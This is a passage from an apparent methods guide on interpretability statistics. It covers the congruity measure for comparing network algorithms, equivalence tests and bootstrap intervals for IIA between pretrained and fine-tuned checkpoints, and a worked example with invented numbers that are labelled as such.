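For the calibration, they compiled each of the six procedures into a network and trained a hundred new networks to respond to interventions as the compiled one did. The new networks had 2 to 6 layers and states of 32 to 2,048 numbers. Networks built from the same procedure scored high against one another. Different sorting procedures scored higher against one another than against the counting procedures, so the score also seems to reflect how different two algorithms are.

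GPT-2 and Pythia were a more realistic test, because earlier studies had found that each family uses its own circuit to complete names and that models of different sizes within a family share it. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of its unimportant attention heads with the outputs those heads produce when the two names are swapped. Scores were high within each family and low between families, which agrees with the earlier studies. However, Pythia-160M looked unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M to GPT-2 Small.

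Congruity does not require the experimenter to name the algorithm, but it does require other assumptions. The experimenter has to know which components matter, and has to assume that the alterations fairly sample the ways to implement the algorithm and that linear similarity captures the relevant differences. The choice of alterations also determines how finely the method can distinguish between algorithms.

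The scores don't have a common scale either. The congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary next tokens and GPT-2 labeling parts of speech is 0.48, slightly above the average of 0.43 for two ways of sorting the same list. The formula can also hide an asymmetry. If the variants of A form a tight cluster and those of B lie scattered around it, p_A can be 1 and p_B 0, which gives the maximum congruity of 1, so it is safer to report both p_A and p_B.

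The calibration may not apply to a fine-tuned checkpoint, because the six hundred networks were each initialized randomly and separately. Altering unimportant heads might change the hidden states more than fine-tuning did, even if fine-tuning replaced an essential step. The variants would then look interchangeable and congruity would be high. Anyone using the method on checkpoints should first test it on two models that share an origin but are known to use different algorithms.

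### Why a non-significant difference is not sameness

Sun and Toneva's statistical test assumes that two models use different algorithms and requires evidence to conclude otherwise. Most tests assume no difference, so a researcher who fails to find one may be tempted to report that the models are the same.

Suppose IIA is 0.90 in the pretrained checkpoint and 0.84 in the fine-tuned one, with 50 separate test pairs for each. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −7 to +19 points. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes drops as large as 19 points. With 2,000 pairs for each, the same scores give an interval of about 4 to 8 points, which is significant. If a non-significant difference counts as evidence that fine-tuning preserved the algorithm, a smaller experiment is more likely to lead to that conclusion.

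An equivalence test treats the checkpoints as different unless the data show otherwise. Before looking at the results, the experimenter fixes a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The checkpoints count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. With a margin of 5 points either way, neither experiment above shows equivalence. The one with 50 pairs is inconclusive, and the interval for the one with 2,000 pairs crosses the margin.

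No single margin suits every comparison. The margin should be wider than the usual spread between training seeds in one checkpoint, or even two runs on the same weights would fail. It should be much smaller than the drop caused by a known change of algorithm, which can be measured on the compiled pairs. If a working variable scores 0.90 and the controls score 0.50, a margin of 5 points allows a loss of one-eighth of the gap between them.

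The confidence interval can come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a score would vary with a different sample of pairs:

1. Record whether each swap succeeded in each checkpoint, using the same list of pairs for both.
2. Draw a new list of the same length at random from the old one, so that some pairs appear twice and others not at all.
3. Compute the difference in IIA on the new list.
4. Repeat 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the differences is the interval.

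This needs no further runs of the model. Keeping each pair's two results together also narrows the interval. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 850 succeed in both checkpoints, 40 only in the pretrained one, 30 only in the fine-tuned one and 80 in neither. IIA falls by 1 point, from 0.89 to 0.88, with an interval from about −2.4 to +0.4 points. Treating the two scores as unrelated would widen the interval to between −3.3 and +1.3 points.

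Pairs that share inputs are not independent, so a thousand pairs built from 40 sentences contain much less information than a thousand built from 2,000. The experimenter should therefore bootstrap by resampling sentences rather than pairs, or by resampling templates if there are only a few of them. The bootstrap also doesn't account for randomness in training. A simple precaution is to compute an interval for each training seed and require every interval to lie inside the margin.

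### A worked comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. The task is hierarchical equality, written as sentences, and the variable is left equality. There are 1,200 test pairs, each with a recipient and a source that both checkpoints answer correctly. The swap should change the answer in half of the pairs, so making no swap scores 0.50. The experimenter fixed a margin of 5 points in advance. The columns show the checkpoint in which the swap takes place.

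| Measurement | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy, all inputs | 84% | 96% |
| Whole-state effect, in raw score | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Effect of separately trained DAS | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| IIA of separate DAS (range over five seeds) | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |
| The same subspaces on unseen templates | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| DAS for a rival variable, the first object | 0.54 | 0.53 |
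| Frozen subspace from the other checkpoint | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| MAS, value from the same checkpoint | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MAS, value from the other checkpoint | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Map fitted on neutral text, value from the other checkpoint | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Random weights, best of 20 networks | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Arbitrary labels | 0.61 | 0.63 |

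The fine-tuned checkpoint is 12 points more accurate, so the experimenter filtered the pairs. Nothing below applies to inputs that only the fine-tuned checkpoint gets right.

Whole-state patching has a clear effect in both checkpoints on a separate set of pairs in which only left equality differs, so the site carries something that affects the answer. DAS has an effect about 20% larger in each checkpoint. The experimenter attributes this difference to the training loss and does not take the rise from 6.1 to 7.8 as evidence of a stronger variable.

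DAS trained separately on each checkpoint finds the variable in both. Their scores differ by 2 points, with a 90% interval from +0.6 to +3.4. The difference is statistically significant, since the 95% interval also excludes zero, but the checkpoints are still equivalent under the margin set in advance. Both subspaces score 3 points lower on unseen templates, so they don't depend much on wording. The rival variable scores close to 0.50, so the site doesn't simply store the first object.

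The frozen subspaces fail in both directions, by 34 and 38 points. They do slightly better than random subspaces, as expected for checkpoints with a common origin. So far, the experimenter knows that the variable's directions have changed but not whether its values still correspond.

MAS shows that a value from the other checkpoint works almost as well as one from the same checkpoint, with losses of 2 and 3 points and intervals inside the margin. The map fitted on neutral text does nearly as well without any task data, so training a map on the task can't have created most of the match.

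None of the 20 random networks scores close to the real checkpoints, so p = 0.048 for each checkpoint. With arbitrary labels, DAS scores 0.61 and 0.63, so it can partly impose a meaningless rule, but far less well than it finds the real one. The verdict is that both checkpoints use left equality but encode it differently.

A different result in one row could change this verdict. If the arbitrary labels had scored 0.90, the high DAS and MAS scores would no longer be evidence of a real variable, and the comparison would be undecided. If separate DAS had scored 0.56 in the fine-tuned checkpoint and the rival variable had scored 0.92, the experimenter could report a change of algorithm.

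### From results to conclusions

The conclusions below assume that whole-state patching has an effect in both checkpoints and that the controls are low, except in the last row.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Separate DAS is equivalent in both, both frozen transfers match it, and values copied through one shared map work in all four directions | Same variable, same code |
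| Separate DAS is equivalent in both, the frozen transfers fail, and MAS works in all four directions | Same variable, new code |
| The hypothesis fits one checkpoint but not the other, where a rival fits on pairs that separate the two | Different algorithm |
| The controls are high, the interval is too wide, the tests disagree in some other way, or no hypothesis fits one of the checkpoints | Undecided |

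The first row requires a shared map because separate maps could hide a reversal of the values. Each verdict covers a single variable, so a claim about the whole algorithm requires the same tests for right equality and for the rule that compares left and right equality.

Concluding that the fine-tuned model uses a different algorithm requires finding an alternative algorithm that passes the swap tests, because a failed swap has too many other explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input into two units, A and B, and outputs yes if either of them is yes. Changing A from no to yes changes the answer, but changing it from yes to no does nothing, because B still holds yes. If fine-tuning had added B as a backup for A, half of the swaps that should change the answer would fail. Counting the two kinds of change separately would show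 that only the yes-to-no swaps fail, and swapping A and B together would make every swap succeed again.
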